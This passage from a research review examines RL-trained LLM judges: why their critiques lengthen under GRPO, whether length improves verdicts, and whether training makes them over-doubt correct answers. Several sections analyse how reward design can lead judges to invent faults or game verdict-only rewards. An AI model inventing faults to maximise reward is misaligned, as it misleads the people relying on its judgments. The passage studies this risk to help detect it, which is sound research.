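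JudgeLRM's critiques grew longer as its accuracy rose substantially, so you can't dismiss all the added length as inflation. But you can't tell from scores at the beginning and end of training whether the later growth helped. A judge's accuracy might stop improving after the first third of training while its critiques keep getting longer. To find out, you would have to measure accuracy and length together at many checkpoints.

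### Longer reasoning may earn more reward

The most benign explanation is that longer critiques are right more often. Suppose a judge only sometimes checks the arithmetic in an answer. If checking leads to more correct verdicts, training will make checking more common, and critiques will get longer because checking takes up space.

By the same logic, critiques should shrink when reasoning doesn't increase reward. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports both growth and shrinkage in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting model for the 7B MR. Judge. Its responses grew longer when it trained on a mixture of two problem sets, ViRL39k and DAPO-MATH-17K, but their length collapsed when it trained on ViRL39k alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to answer questions about audio without reasoning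 first, so the length of its responses fell almost to zero. A judge's critiques could presumably shrink in the same way if its training pairs were easy enough to judge without reasoning.

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) offers a more encouraging example. A model learned to turn problems into programs, with a reward based on the results of running them in a solver. During training, its reasoning grew longer as its accuracy improved, but its code stayed about the same length. If training had favored long output for its own sake, the code might have grown longer too, although programs are harder to pad than arguments.

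Those three models all solve problems, and there is less evidence about judges. Pi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning often favors longer responses, but they don't compare the rewards of long and short critiques. *Beyond the Verdict* includes a more direct test, in which a length penalty applied throughout training cut the median output from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and the judge's success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. Some of the removed text had apparently helped the judge succeed. But the penalty also cut the median number of turns from 10 to 7, so the judge may have done worse because it had fewer chances to investigate rather than less room to think.

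JudgeLRM's results point the other way. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning lowered the judge's F1 score, so pushing its reasoning past the length it reached under the ordinary reward did not help.

### Long mistakes get a weaker penalty

Researchers often took the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, as a sign that it was developing more advanced reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of this growth may come from GRPO's division by length. In a group of eight critiques with six right, where the advantages are −1.73 and +0.58, each token's share is:

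| Length of critique | Per token, if wrong | Per token, if right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | −0.0035 | +0.0012 |
| 2,000 tokens | −0.0009 | +0.0003 |
| 4,096 tokens | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

GRPO favors short critiques when they are correct and long ones when they are wrong, and it barely penalizes the individual tokens in a wrong critique that runs to the 4,096-token cap.

Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics by removing the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. With this corrected version, which they call Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped getting longer during training, and the model reasoned as well as before. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides weaker evidence. In that paper, a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained only on right responses. This fits the theory, because only the wrong responses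 carry an incentive to be long. But adding wrong responses also changes the training in other ways, so the difference in length may not come from the division alone.

The bias need not make the average output longer. In the group of eight, the advantages of the six right critiques add up to 3.46 and those of the two wrong ones to −3.46, so the push to shorten right critiques has the same total weight as the push to lengthen wrong ones. The two should roughly cancel out if right and wrong critiques are equally long and the model has no signal, while writing, of which kind it is producing. If it does have such a signal, they stop cancelling, because the model can then learn to write less when a critique is likely to be right and more when it is likely to be wrong.

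A judge comparing two advertisements has fewer signs that its reasoning is going wrong than a model stuck on an integral, since a critique that ends in the wrong verdict may look much like one that ends in the right verdict. The bias may therefore matter less for pairwise judges than for models that solve mathematics problems, except when a judge has to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers.

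*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that harder training questions strengthen the length bias because the model gets more of them wrong. GRPO's arithmetic makes this doubtful. If six critiques out of eight are wrong, each wrong one has an advantage of only −0.58, and their total is −3.46, the same as when two are wrong. Harder questions may lengthen outputs simply because they take more work.

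At least two judge recipes, RM-R1 and the one from Wang and colleagues, divide by length in their loss. Wang and colleagues' judges did start to write excessively long outputs late in training, but under a reward for the critique itself. JudgeLRM's printed objective has no such division, but it has no sum over tokens either. It treats the judge's two scores as a single action, so it doesn't show how the code handled the critique. J1 and RRM both use the open-source training library verl, but that alone doesn't show whether they divide by length.

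Published formulas don't reliably show whether the training code divides by length. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them did, although PPO's formula doesn't. The experiments on this bias all used models that solve problems, not judges. To test for the bias in a judge, researchers could train it twice, with and without the division, and compare the lengths of its right and wrong critiques.

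### Habits from earlier training

Some judges write at length because their starting models already did. MR. Judge provides the best evidence, because Pi and colleagues trained judges both with and without a warm-up in which they imitated long examples. The judges without the warm-up became more accurate but seldom went back to re-evaluate an answer. Repetition and endless reasoning appeared in the judges that had the warm-up. Adding the warm-up to reinforcement learning still raised the 7B judge's score on VL-RewardBench from 72.7 to 75.5, while the warm-up alone gave 70.3.

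The same explanation fits the contrast between J1 and RRM. J1 started from an ordinary Llama model and settled at around 500 tokens, while RRM's starting model used self-checking phrases in more than half of its judgments before any training as a judge. The two also differ in their data, prompts and length caps, so the contrast is weak evidence by itself.

Even models with no special training in reasoning may reflect on their own work as they write. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "wait" and "Aha". R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

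Reinforcement learning does not always make responses longer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training, whether the rewards were clean or contained deliberate errors. Neither model was being trained as a judge, but the result is a reason not to infer growth from a single measurement. A judge that writes 2,000 tokens after training may have written 3,000 before.

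### What a token cap does to the curve

A length cap can hide growth in the average, since a JudgeLRM critique that would have run to 6,000 tokens counts as only 2,048. It can also limit growth itself, because a critique cut off before its verdict can't earn the reward for a correct one. The penalty for being cut off depends on the training recipe. J1 gives an unfinished critique 0, the same as a wrong verdict. In JudgeLRM, a well-formatted critique that ranks the answers wrongly gets 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, but one that ends before giving any scores would get −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5 if both penalties apply. JudgeLRM's critiques still grew, probably because most were well below the cap.

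The cap also can't explain why J1 levelled off, since 500 tokens is only about an eighth of the 4,096 allowed. But an average of 500 could hide some runaway critiques. If 2% of them ran to 4,096 tokens and the rest averaged 430, the overall average would be 503. The share of outputs that hit the cap or a count of failures would reveal these runaway critiques. *Beyond the Verdict* plots aborted attempts separately for its judge, and in MR. Judge the falling format reward revealed the problem.

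## Does a longer critique give a better verdict?

If longer critiques led to better verdicts, their growth during training would be worth the extra compute. A direct test would vary the length of a judge's critiques while keeping the judge, the items and the prompt the same. Few experiments come close to this test. Most compare a judge that writes a critique with one that writes none, which doesn't show whether a longer critique is better than a short one, because a judge might need its first 200 tokens of reasoning but gain nothing from the next 2,000.

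### A small bonus for longer reasoning

JudgeLRM added a bonus to the training reward for reasoning above 120 tokens. The bonus lowered the judge's F1 on PandaLM but not its agreement with the human labels. Precision rose slightly, from 74.90 to 75.81, while recall fell from 75.74 to 69.19.

The judge could agree with people just as often and still score worse because agreement and recall weight the labels differently. PandaLM has three labels (first answer wins, second answer wins, tie), and agreement counts matching verdicts. Recall here must be an average over the three labels with equal weight, since recall weighted by frequency would equal agreement. Ties therefore count as much as either of the other labels, even though they make up only about 10% of the items.

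Agreement could stay the same while average recall falls by 6.55 points if the judge's recall dropped by about 25 points on ties and rose by about 3 points on both wins and losses. In 1,000 items, the judge would miss 25 more ties and catch 25 more wins or losses. Perhaps a judge that keeps writing tends to find some difference between the answers. If you only need to know which answer is better, the two judges may be equally useful. Chen and colleagues also report scores with the ties removed, but not for the judge with the bonus.

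A threshold of 120 tokens, about 90 words, is also a weak test of length, because reasoning of 121 tokens earns the same bonus as reasoning of 1,500. At least some of JudgeLRM's ordinary critiques were already far longer than the threshold. One that compares two sets of study notes on American history runs to more than 300 words. If every critique in a group earns the bonus, it has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward.

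The bonus matters when some critiques in a group pass the threshold and others don't. GRPO can then give it far more weight than its size suggests, as with JudgeLRM's confidence bonus. The bonus could have hurt the judge by weakening the effect of the terms that teach accurate scoring, which added almost 5 points of F1, even if longer reasoning isn't harmful in itself. The experiment gives no reason to reward a judge for slightly longer reasoning, but it doesn't show whether 1,000 tokens are better than 300.

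### One word or 8,192 tokens

*SLMJury* varied the length much more, using models that had not been trained as judges. Thirteen small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judged the same solutions under two conditions. In one, they had 10 tokens and answered only "correct" or "incorrect". In the other, they had up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned before answering. Each condition covered 64,824 judgments over eight sets of questions, and a program determined the right verdicts by checking the solutions' final answers.

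Longer critiques go with better verdicts in some results and worse ones in others, even for the same model. GSM-Plus is a set of altered grade-school mathematics problems, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two words a sentence refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, one word | GSM-Plus, reasoned | WinoGrande, one word | WinoGrande, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.61 | 67.47 | 48.62 | 70.52 |
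| Qwen2.5-3B | 96.01 | 85.50 | 58.52 | 65.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.74 | 91.59 | 71.43 | 94.55 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 95.33 | 96.18 | 91.75 | 90.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.43 | 89.67 | 91.55 | 75.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.45 | 90.04 | 93.84 | 94.32 |

*SLMJury* attributes the split to the type of task, arguing that reasoning adds little in mathematics because the answers are easy to match, while the pronouns in WinoGrande need working out step by step. But the judges received the reference answer, so on WinoGrande they only had to compare the student's choice with the correct one. Several models did this with over 90% accuracy when they answered in one word, and Llama-3.1-8B was much less accurate when it reasoned.

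A judge's accuracy when it answers in one word seems to matter at least as much. On GSM-Plus, all five judges that scored below 90% with one word improved when they reasoned, and seven of the eight that scored above 90% got worse. On WinoGrande, seven of the eight below 90% improved, and three of the five above it got worse. Some of this is inevitable, since a judge at 97% has little room to improve. But Qwen2.5-3B dropped by more than 10 points, which is too much for a ceiling to explain. Unfinished critiques don't explain it either, because that judge gave a readable verdict 99.8% of the time. *SLMJury* attributes the drop to the judge trusting the student's plausible steps too much.

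The two conditions differ in more than length. The prompt for one-word verdicts tells the judge to look only at the final answer, which is also all the program checks. The Qwen3 models also switch from deterministic output to a thinking mode with random sampling. Some of the loss on GSM-Plus may therefore come from the prompt or the sampling.

*SLMJury* also tested whether reasoning makes judges easier to steer, by adding one of six system prompts that told the judge to be, for example, strict, lenient or concerned with safety. Reasoning had no consistent effect across the five models. For Phi-4-mini, the gap between the best and worst prompts grew from 1.06 points with one-word verdicts to 11.74 with reasoning. It also grew for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but by less than a point each. It shrank from 10.49 to 6.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.39 to 0.30 for Qwen3-4B.

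### Turning reasoning on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch for long reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison with the same prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested both modes on RewardBench. The judges chose between two answers without a reference answer, and saw each pair in both orders. Apart from the reasoning, only the sampling settings differed, and only slightly.

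| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, off | 63.97 | 44.52 | 47.77 | 51.53 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, on | 83.03 | 46.60 | 48.11 | 70.32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, off | 86.45 | 46.60 | 71.59 | 65.79 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, on | 93.02 | 60.14 | 71.69 | 86.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, off | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, on | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 |

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking helped most on the reasoning items, which are mathematics and code, raising scores by around 20 points at every model size. *SLMJury* seems to have found the opposite for mathematics, probably because its judges had a reference answer and only had to check for a match, not work out which answer was right. Another result from the first paper supports this. With thinking off, giving the 4B judge a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score on the reasoning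 items from 77.06 to 85.65, almost half the gain from thinking.

A critique also can't supply ability that the model lacks. The 0.6B judge gained almost nothing on hard chat and safety, where it stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. On safety, a written rubric helped the 4B judge more than thinking did, raising its score to 95.34 without long reasoning. Presumably the judge lacked a standard for what counted as a good refusal, and thinking more about the two answers couldn't provide one.

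### Trained judges that skip the critique

A critique might matter less for a trained judge, because training can also improve the verdicts it gives without writing a critique first. Two papers describe training judges both with and without critiques.

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that checks mathematics solutions one piece at a time. To label a piece, they had a model finish the solution 16 times from just before it and 16 times from just after it. The piece counted as good if the success rate did not drop. GRPO then rewarded the judge for matching these labels. They trained a comparison judge with the same reinforcement learning, but it gave its verdict straight away.

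They tested both on ProcessBench, where the judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution. The score combines the judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and its accuracy on those with wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

| StepWiser judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict, supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Immediate verdict, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
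| Critique first, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

At 1.5B, reinforcement learning improved the score by about 10 points without any critique, and the critique added only 1.9. At 7B, the critique added 12.6. Xiong and colleagues suggest that critiques help the larger model more because it has more reasoning ability, which fits the poor results of Qwen3-0.6B. The size of the gain may also depend on the training run. When they left the labels slightly unbalanced, with 56.5% good instead of 50%, the score of the 7B judge with critiques fell to 47.9, the same drop as from removing the critique.

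Checking a step of algebra is close to the ideal case for reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* allows a broader comparison between its RRM judges and their DirectJudge counterparts, which had the same starting models and training pairs but learned to answer without reasoning.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge 7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
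| RRM 7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
| DirectJudge 32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM 32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

With its critiques, RRM scores higher than DirectJudge on mathematics and code, by 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 at 32B. Averaged over the other three groups, DirectJudge scores slightly higher at both sizes, with 80.4 against 79.6 at 7B and 90.2 against 88.8 at 32B. On PandaLM, however, RRM's agreement with people is 2 to 3 points higher than DirectJudge's. On everyday requests, then, allowing thousands of tokens of reasoning led to anything from a small loss to a small gain.

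The most surprising results are in the hard chat column. Thinking raised the score of Qwen3-4B, which had no training as a judge, by almost 19 points. For the trained judges, it raised the score by 0.7 points at 7B and lowered it by 4.0 at 32B. Training may have enabled DirectJudge to do without much of the written reasoning that an untrained model needs. The models and prompts differ, so I would treat this as a hypothesis to test.

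 The paper also doesn't specify whether DirectJudge learned by reinforcement learning, so the training method may account for part of the difference.

### Cutting critiques short

*Reward Reasoning Model* comes closest to testing length directly in another experiment, which limited how many tokens already trained RRM judges at 7B, 14B and 32B could use for thinking. A judge that reached the limit had to stop and give its verdict within 100 more tokens, which was enough because the judges never needed more than that after they finished thinking. Each judge saw the same items and prompt under every limit.

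Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at all three model sizes. This is decent evidence against widespread harmful overthinking in RRM on these items, because if the judges had often reached the right verdict early and then changed it to a wrong one, accuracy should have peaked at some middle limit and then fallen. Longer reasoning could still have made some right verdicts wrong, as long as it corrected more verdicts than it spoiled.

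The experiment has two weaknesses. A length limit cuts off critiques that would have run longer, and a critique cut off halfway through checking answer A is worse than one written to be short. Some of the benefit of a higher limit may therefore come just from cutting off fewer critiques. A limit also can't make a critique longer than the judge would otherwise write, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training made RRM write twice as much.

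### Writing several critiques instead

A judge can also use its tokens to write several separate critiques of the same pair and take the majority verdict. Voting over 16 critiques per pair raised RRM's RewardBench score from 82.2 to 84.8 at 7B and from 91.2 to 91.9 at 32B. Voting over eight raised the ProcessBench scores of Xiong and colleagues' 7B judges by 1.3 to 2.2 points.

These gains are small for 8 or 16 times the text. If the 7B RRM judge had the same 17.8% chance of error on every pair, independently each time, a vote of 16 would be right more than 99% of the time. The vote gained only 2.6 points, which means that the judge mostly fails on the same pairs each time. More text of the same kind did little to fix its consistent errors on safety, where the vote raised its score only from 80.7 to 81.3, well below the 85.5 that DirectJudge got without reasoning.

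Making more comparisons between answers doesn't add much either. To pick the best of eight solutions to a mathematics problem, the 7B judge can run a knockout tournament, which takes 7 comparisons, or compare every pair, which takes 28. The tournament chose a correct solution 88.2% of the time, and comparing every pair did so 88.5% of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7%, because for some problems none of the eight solutions was right.

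### Critiques that never reach a verdict

RRM had 100 tokens reserved for its verdict, but many judges have none. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO to compare answers in English and several Indian languages. The judge scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but 83.7 with a cap of 4,096 tokens, because some critiques hit the cap before reaching a verdict.

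If the cap changed nothing else, at least 4.6% of the critiques must have reached it before they were finished. The share is probably higher, since some of the unfinished critiques would have ended in a wrong verdict anyway. This happened even though the training reward strongly discouraged it. The judge lost 8 points for an unreadable verdict, while the base reward for a readable one never fell below −6, however wrong it was.

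The judge loses these points because of the cap, not because it reasons badly, and a higher cap or a forced verdict would recover many of them. Raj and colleagues advise checking how often a judge finishes within the cap you use in training, before trusting its score. Otherwise you might conclude that long critiques lead to bad judgments when the judge was cut off before giving a verdict.

### Hard items draw long critiques

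A judge's longer critiques are very likely wrong more often, but this doesn't show that length causes the errors, because difficult pairs make a judge both write more and err more. Testing the effect of length requires an experiment.

Suppose a judge sees 70 easy pairs and 30 hard ones. It writes 300 tokens on each easy pair and gets 95% right, and 1,200 tokens on each hard pair and gets 65% right. Its long critiques are wrong seven times as often as its short ones. But if capping every critique at 300 tokens lowers accuracy on the hard pairs to 55%, overall accuracy drops from 86% to 83%, so the extra length was helping.

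The Qwen3 comparison provides some evidence that judges behave this way. For the 4B model, turning on thinking multiplied the computation by 1.47 on ordinary chat, 1.87 on hard chat and 2.45 on the reasoning items. The evidence is weak because the figures also include the computation used to read the prompt, so the same critique gives a larger multiple when the prompt is short.

Comparing long and short critiques of the same pair would remove the difference in difficulty between pairs, but mistakes could still make critiques longer. A judge that misreads an answer early in its critique may write more because it keeps running into contradictions, and cutting the critique short wouldn't correct the misreading. Length and accuracy can also rise together over training without one causing the other, simply because both depend on the number of training steps.

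### An experiment that would settle it

Setting the critique's length directly avoids these problems. You would take a judge from just before and just after reinforcement learning and have both versions judge the same pairs at several fixed lengths, say 0, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. You would shorten a critique by stopping it and forcing a verdict, as in the RRM experiment, and lengthen one by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning. Both versions would judge each pair in both orders, with several samples at each length. You would sort the pairs by difficulty beforehand, using the error rates of other judges.

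Suppose the trained judge's accuracy stops rising at 300 tokens, but it writes 900 when uninterrupted. The last 600 tokens are then wasted, or harmful if accuracy falls over that stretch. If the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning also writes 900 tokens and stops improving at 300, reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem. Interrupting a critique itself lowers accuracy, so the experiment would also need judges that learned to write short critiques. It should also compare each long critique with a vote among several short ones that use the same total number of tokens.

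The size of the benchmark also matters. If two critique lengths lead to different results on 10% of pairs, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 1.1 points with RewardBench's 2,985 pairs and 3.3 points with JudgeBench's 350. Many of the effects of length in trained judges are only 1 or 2 points, so JudgeBench alone is too small to detect them.

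## Does the training make judges doubt too much?

A judge with room for a long critique can keep looking for faults in a good answer that may have none. Training could make judges more suspicious without anyone noticing, because overall accuracy can rise at the same time. Most tests of pairwise judges wouldn't reveal the change either. The best evidence comes from judges that give each answer its own verdict or score, and nearly all of it concerns mathematics and code.

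### Three ways to measure doubt

Excessive doubt can show up in three rates:

- **False rejection rate:** of the correct answers, the share that the judge rejects.
- **Reversal rate:** of the critiques that first reach the correct verdict, the share that end with the wrong one.
- **Invented-fault rate:** of the faults that the judge names, the share that don't exist.

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, half of them correct, before and after training. These numbers are invented:

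| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 450 | 400 |
| Correct answers rejected | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% |

The judge's accuracy rises by 15 points even though it rejects twice as many correct answers. Reading the rejections wouldn't reveal the change, because one in five is mistaken both before and after. The effect on accuracy also depends on how many of the answers are correct. If 900 of the 1,000 were correct, the same change in the judge would lower its accuracy from 85% to 80%.

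A judge can also reject a correct answer because it lacks knowledge of a theorem or misreads a line, so a high false rejection rate doesn't prove that its complaints are invented or trivial. Someone has to check each fault the judge reports to find out.

The reversal rate should also be compared with how often the judge corrects its initial mistakes. Suppose a judge is right at first on 700 of 1,000 answers, then changes 70 of those verdicts to wrong ones. Its reversal rate is 10%. But if it also corrects 120 of the 300 verdicts it first got wrong, it ends up with 50 more correct verdicts than it started with.

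Faulty labels can hide false rejections. *TinyV* (2025) examined mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong and found that 38.5% of them were correct. A judge that rejects one of these correct answers agrees with the label, so a test counts the rejection as correct and training rewards it. The figure applies to one checker and one dataset.

### How rewarding verdicts could encourage doubt

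If the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge maximizes it by rejecting any answer that is more likely wrong than right. When most training answers are wrong, this means rejecting whenever it can't tell whether an answer is right.

This incentive could be strong. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained their judge on problems that their solver, Qwen3-8B, each gets right less than 20% of the time, including some it never gets right. A judge that rejected every first attempt would be right more than 80% of the time without reading any of them.

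Balancing the labels over the whole dataset doesn't fully solve this. *Heimdall* (2025), which describes using reinforcement learning to train a judge of math solutions, points out that the hardest problems may yield no correct solutions to train on, and the easiest may yield no wrong ones. The judge may then become pessimistic about hard problems and optimistic about easy ones. It could reject a correct solution just because the problem looks difficult.

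### A judge that started out accepting everything

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used GRPO to turn Qwen3-8B into a judge called Explanatory Verifier. It sees a problem and two solutions, and rates each from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be correct, so it can mark both as wrong. For a rating $v$, the reward is

$$\log(0.1+0.08v)\ \text{if the solution is correct},\qquad \log(0.9-0.08v)\ \text{if it is wrong}$$

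and the judge receives the sum over the two solutions. Rating a correct solution 10 earns −0.11, rating it 5 earns −0.69, and rating it 0 earns −2.30. For a wrong solution, the values for 10 and 0 swap. Doubting a correct solution therefore costs as much as trusting a wrong one, and any lean toward rejection would have to come from somewhere else, such as the data.

Before training, the model rated almost every solution highly, with ratings clustered at 10, and about half the solutions were correct whatever their rating. Garg and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy during training on three groups of held-out pairs, in which both solutions, only one, or neither was correct. They report that the judge became reliable in all three groups.

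Excessive doubt would show up in the pairs with two correct solutions. Garg and colleagues plot the accuracy for these pairs but don't give the figures. The starting model rated nearly everything 10, so it should already have done well on these pairs, and its false rejection rate must have started near zero. Training could hardly have lowered that rate and probably raised it somewhat. That would be a reasonable tradeoff for a judge that had been accepting wrong solutions as readily as correct ones.

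After training, the ratings spread over the scale and matched the solutions' actual chance of being correct much more closely. This is good evidence that the judge did not doubt too much on average, because a rating of 3 is not too harsh if 30% of the solutions that receive it are correct.

But a well-calibrated judge can still reject many correct solutions. Of 100 solutions it rates 4 out of 10, 40 are correct, and a cutoff at 5 rejects all 40. With ratings, you can at least lower the cutoff afterwards, which you can't do with a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect".

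A second stage of training added programming problems, and the ratings began to bunch around 5. The reward encourages these doubtful-looking ratings when a judge can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, rating them all 5 earns −0.69 per solution, while rating them all 10 earns −1.20. Some critiques were also getting cut off. Garg and colleagues suspected that the problems were too hard for the token limit, which would mean the judge needed more room to reason. They doubled the limit to 16,384 and removed the hardest problems, among other changes.

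The way the judge was used also provides some indirect evidence. The method generated new solutions only when the judge rated both current ones wrong, so a judge that often rejected correct solutions would have caused many unnecessary retries. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, this method reached 77% accuracy using 75% of the tokens that majority voting needed. Frequent false rejections would have made such a reduction difficult, although majority voting itself uses many tokens.

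### Right to reject, wrong about the reason

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs and identified a gap in their own reward. The judge lists any faults it finds and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. If the output has the right format, the reward is

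$$R=1-|s'-s|$$

where $s'$ is the judge's score and $s$ is the score from a human expert. Suppose a proof fails because its induction step is invalid. A judge that gives it 0 but blames a perfectly good piece of algebra still gets the full reward.

The reward discourages inventing faults in sound proofs, because giving 0.5 instead of 1 loses half of it. But an unsure judge may still get the highest expected reward by reporting a fault. Suppose the expert's score has a 40% chance of being 1, a 30% chance of being 0.5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The judge's expected reward is 0.55 for giving a 1, 0.65 for a 0.5 and 0.45 for a 0. Its best choice is 0.5, even though 1 is the most likely score, and to justify a 0.5 it has to name some minor fault. This follows from the formula alone and doesn't show whether the judge learned to do it.

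Shao and colleagues dealt with invented faults by adding a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the judge's score. They used reinforcement learning to train it to predict the grades that experts gave the judge's analyses. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score supported by an invented fault could receive no reward. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed equally accurate.

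The judge could give better reasons without losing accuracy. But the second model provided both the training reward and the final grades, so some of the rise may come from the judge learning what that model grades highly. The average grade also doesn't measure how often the judge invents faults, since an average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of the analyses were worthless or that 30% were half right.

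Shao and colleagues also used their final model to search for proofs that could pass 64 separate checks, and it found one for every contest problem it fully solved. This is evidence against excessive doubt, but the size of the search weakens it. If the judge invented a fault in 5% of its checks on a sound proof, independently each time, the proof would pass all 64 checks only 3.8% of the time. But the search kept a pool of 64 candidates and ran for up to 16 rounds, so if most of the candidates were sound, at least one would probably still pass.

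Wu and Raghunathan give examples of a judge's feedback before and after training. The judge learned mainly by imitating a version of itself that could see the reference solution. It was also rewarded for correct verdicts, so reinforcement learning was only part of its training.

In three of the examples, the untrained judge correctly rejects a wrong answer and then reverses itself and accepts it. In one, the correct answer is 48 and the student gives 54. The judge writes that the count is not 54, then calculates 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and marks the student correct. This reasoning is incoherent, but it is the opposite of excessive doubt because the judge changes its verdict in the student's favor.

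The trained judge's feedback supports rejection in all three cases, but some of the faults it lists are not real. In a problem about a watch that loses time, the judge marks the student's elapsed time of 140 hours as wrong, then calculates the correct time as 140 hours. In the counting problem, it criticizes the student for overlooking cases where two even factors are not both divisible by 2, which is impossible. Both verdicts are correct, so a reward for correct verdicts would reinforce these false criticisms.

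Wu and Raghunathan show seven comparisons like these and report no rates. All seven involve wrong answers, so we can't tell from them whether the trained judge rejects correct answers more often. The paper's precision figures are more informative. When the two judges had accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained judge were three to five times as likely to be correct. So it must have accepted more correct solutions, though this may be partly because its better feedback led to more of them.

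A judge rewarded only for its verdicts barely improved the solver that received its feedback. Adding a grade for the feedback, as Shao and colleagues had done, also had little effect, but the researchers had to use GPT-5.2 in place of Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier. The researchers measured the solver's accuracy, so neither result measures the judge's doubt directly.

### Untrained judges invent faults too

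Models can doubt too much without any training as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* prompted general models to judge whether a stronger model's solution to a visual puzzle or programming problem was correct. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the puzzle and the solution, it rejected 25 of 72 correct solutions (35%). When it also saw the solver's explanation, it rejected only 3, but it accepted 33 of the 47 wrong solutions, up from 19.

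Another model read the judges' critiques and classified their errors. It found that false acceptances mostly come from too little checking. In false rejections, the judge usually does plenty of work but "argues its way into rejecting the correct answer", for example by deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. Nobody had compared these classifications with human ones, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

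In one example, a program passes all ten of its tests, and the solver and a second model acting as critic agree that it is correct. The judge rejects it for a Python indexing bug that the preceding line of code prevents. The judge then gives two different outputs for the same input, neither of which the program produces.

Any objection to a correct solution must rest on an invented fault, so the share of objections made to correct solutions gives a rough estimate of how often critics invent faults. On programming problems, this share was 33% for Qwen3.5-35B and 15% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B. On the puzzles, it was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are minimums, since a critic can also invent faults in a wrong solution. The paper suggests that invented faults are more common in code because a false account of what a program does sounds plausible to a reader who doesn't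 run the program.

Instructions can also make a judge too suspicious. The original prompt told judges to distrust the solver's defense and construct their own tests. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the average of the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting rose from 0.661 to 0.746 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge that saw only the solution. The 122B judge hardly changed, and gpt-oss-20B got worse, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable. Comparisons of a judge before and after training should therefore use the same prompt, because the effect of a changed prompt could be mistaken for an effect of training.

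### Do second thoughts do more harm than good?

The most detailed evidence on reversals comes from models that solve problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 312 solutions in which a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being prompted to continue. The 221 solutions that contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" had 12% lower accuracy than the rest. Zhou and colleagues take this as further evidence of overthinking, but harder problems could explain both the reconsidering and the errors.

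They also controlled the length of the reasoning directly and read 80 cases in which a correct answer became wrong as the model continued. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one case, it reached the correct answer, 220, then decided it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

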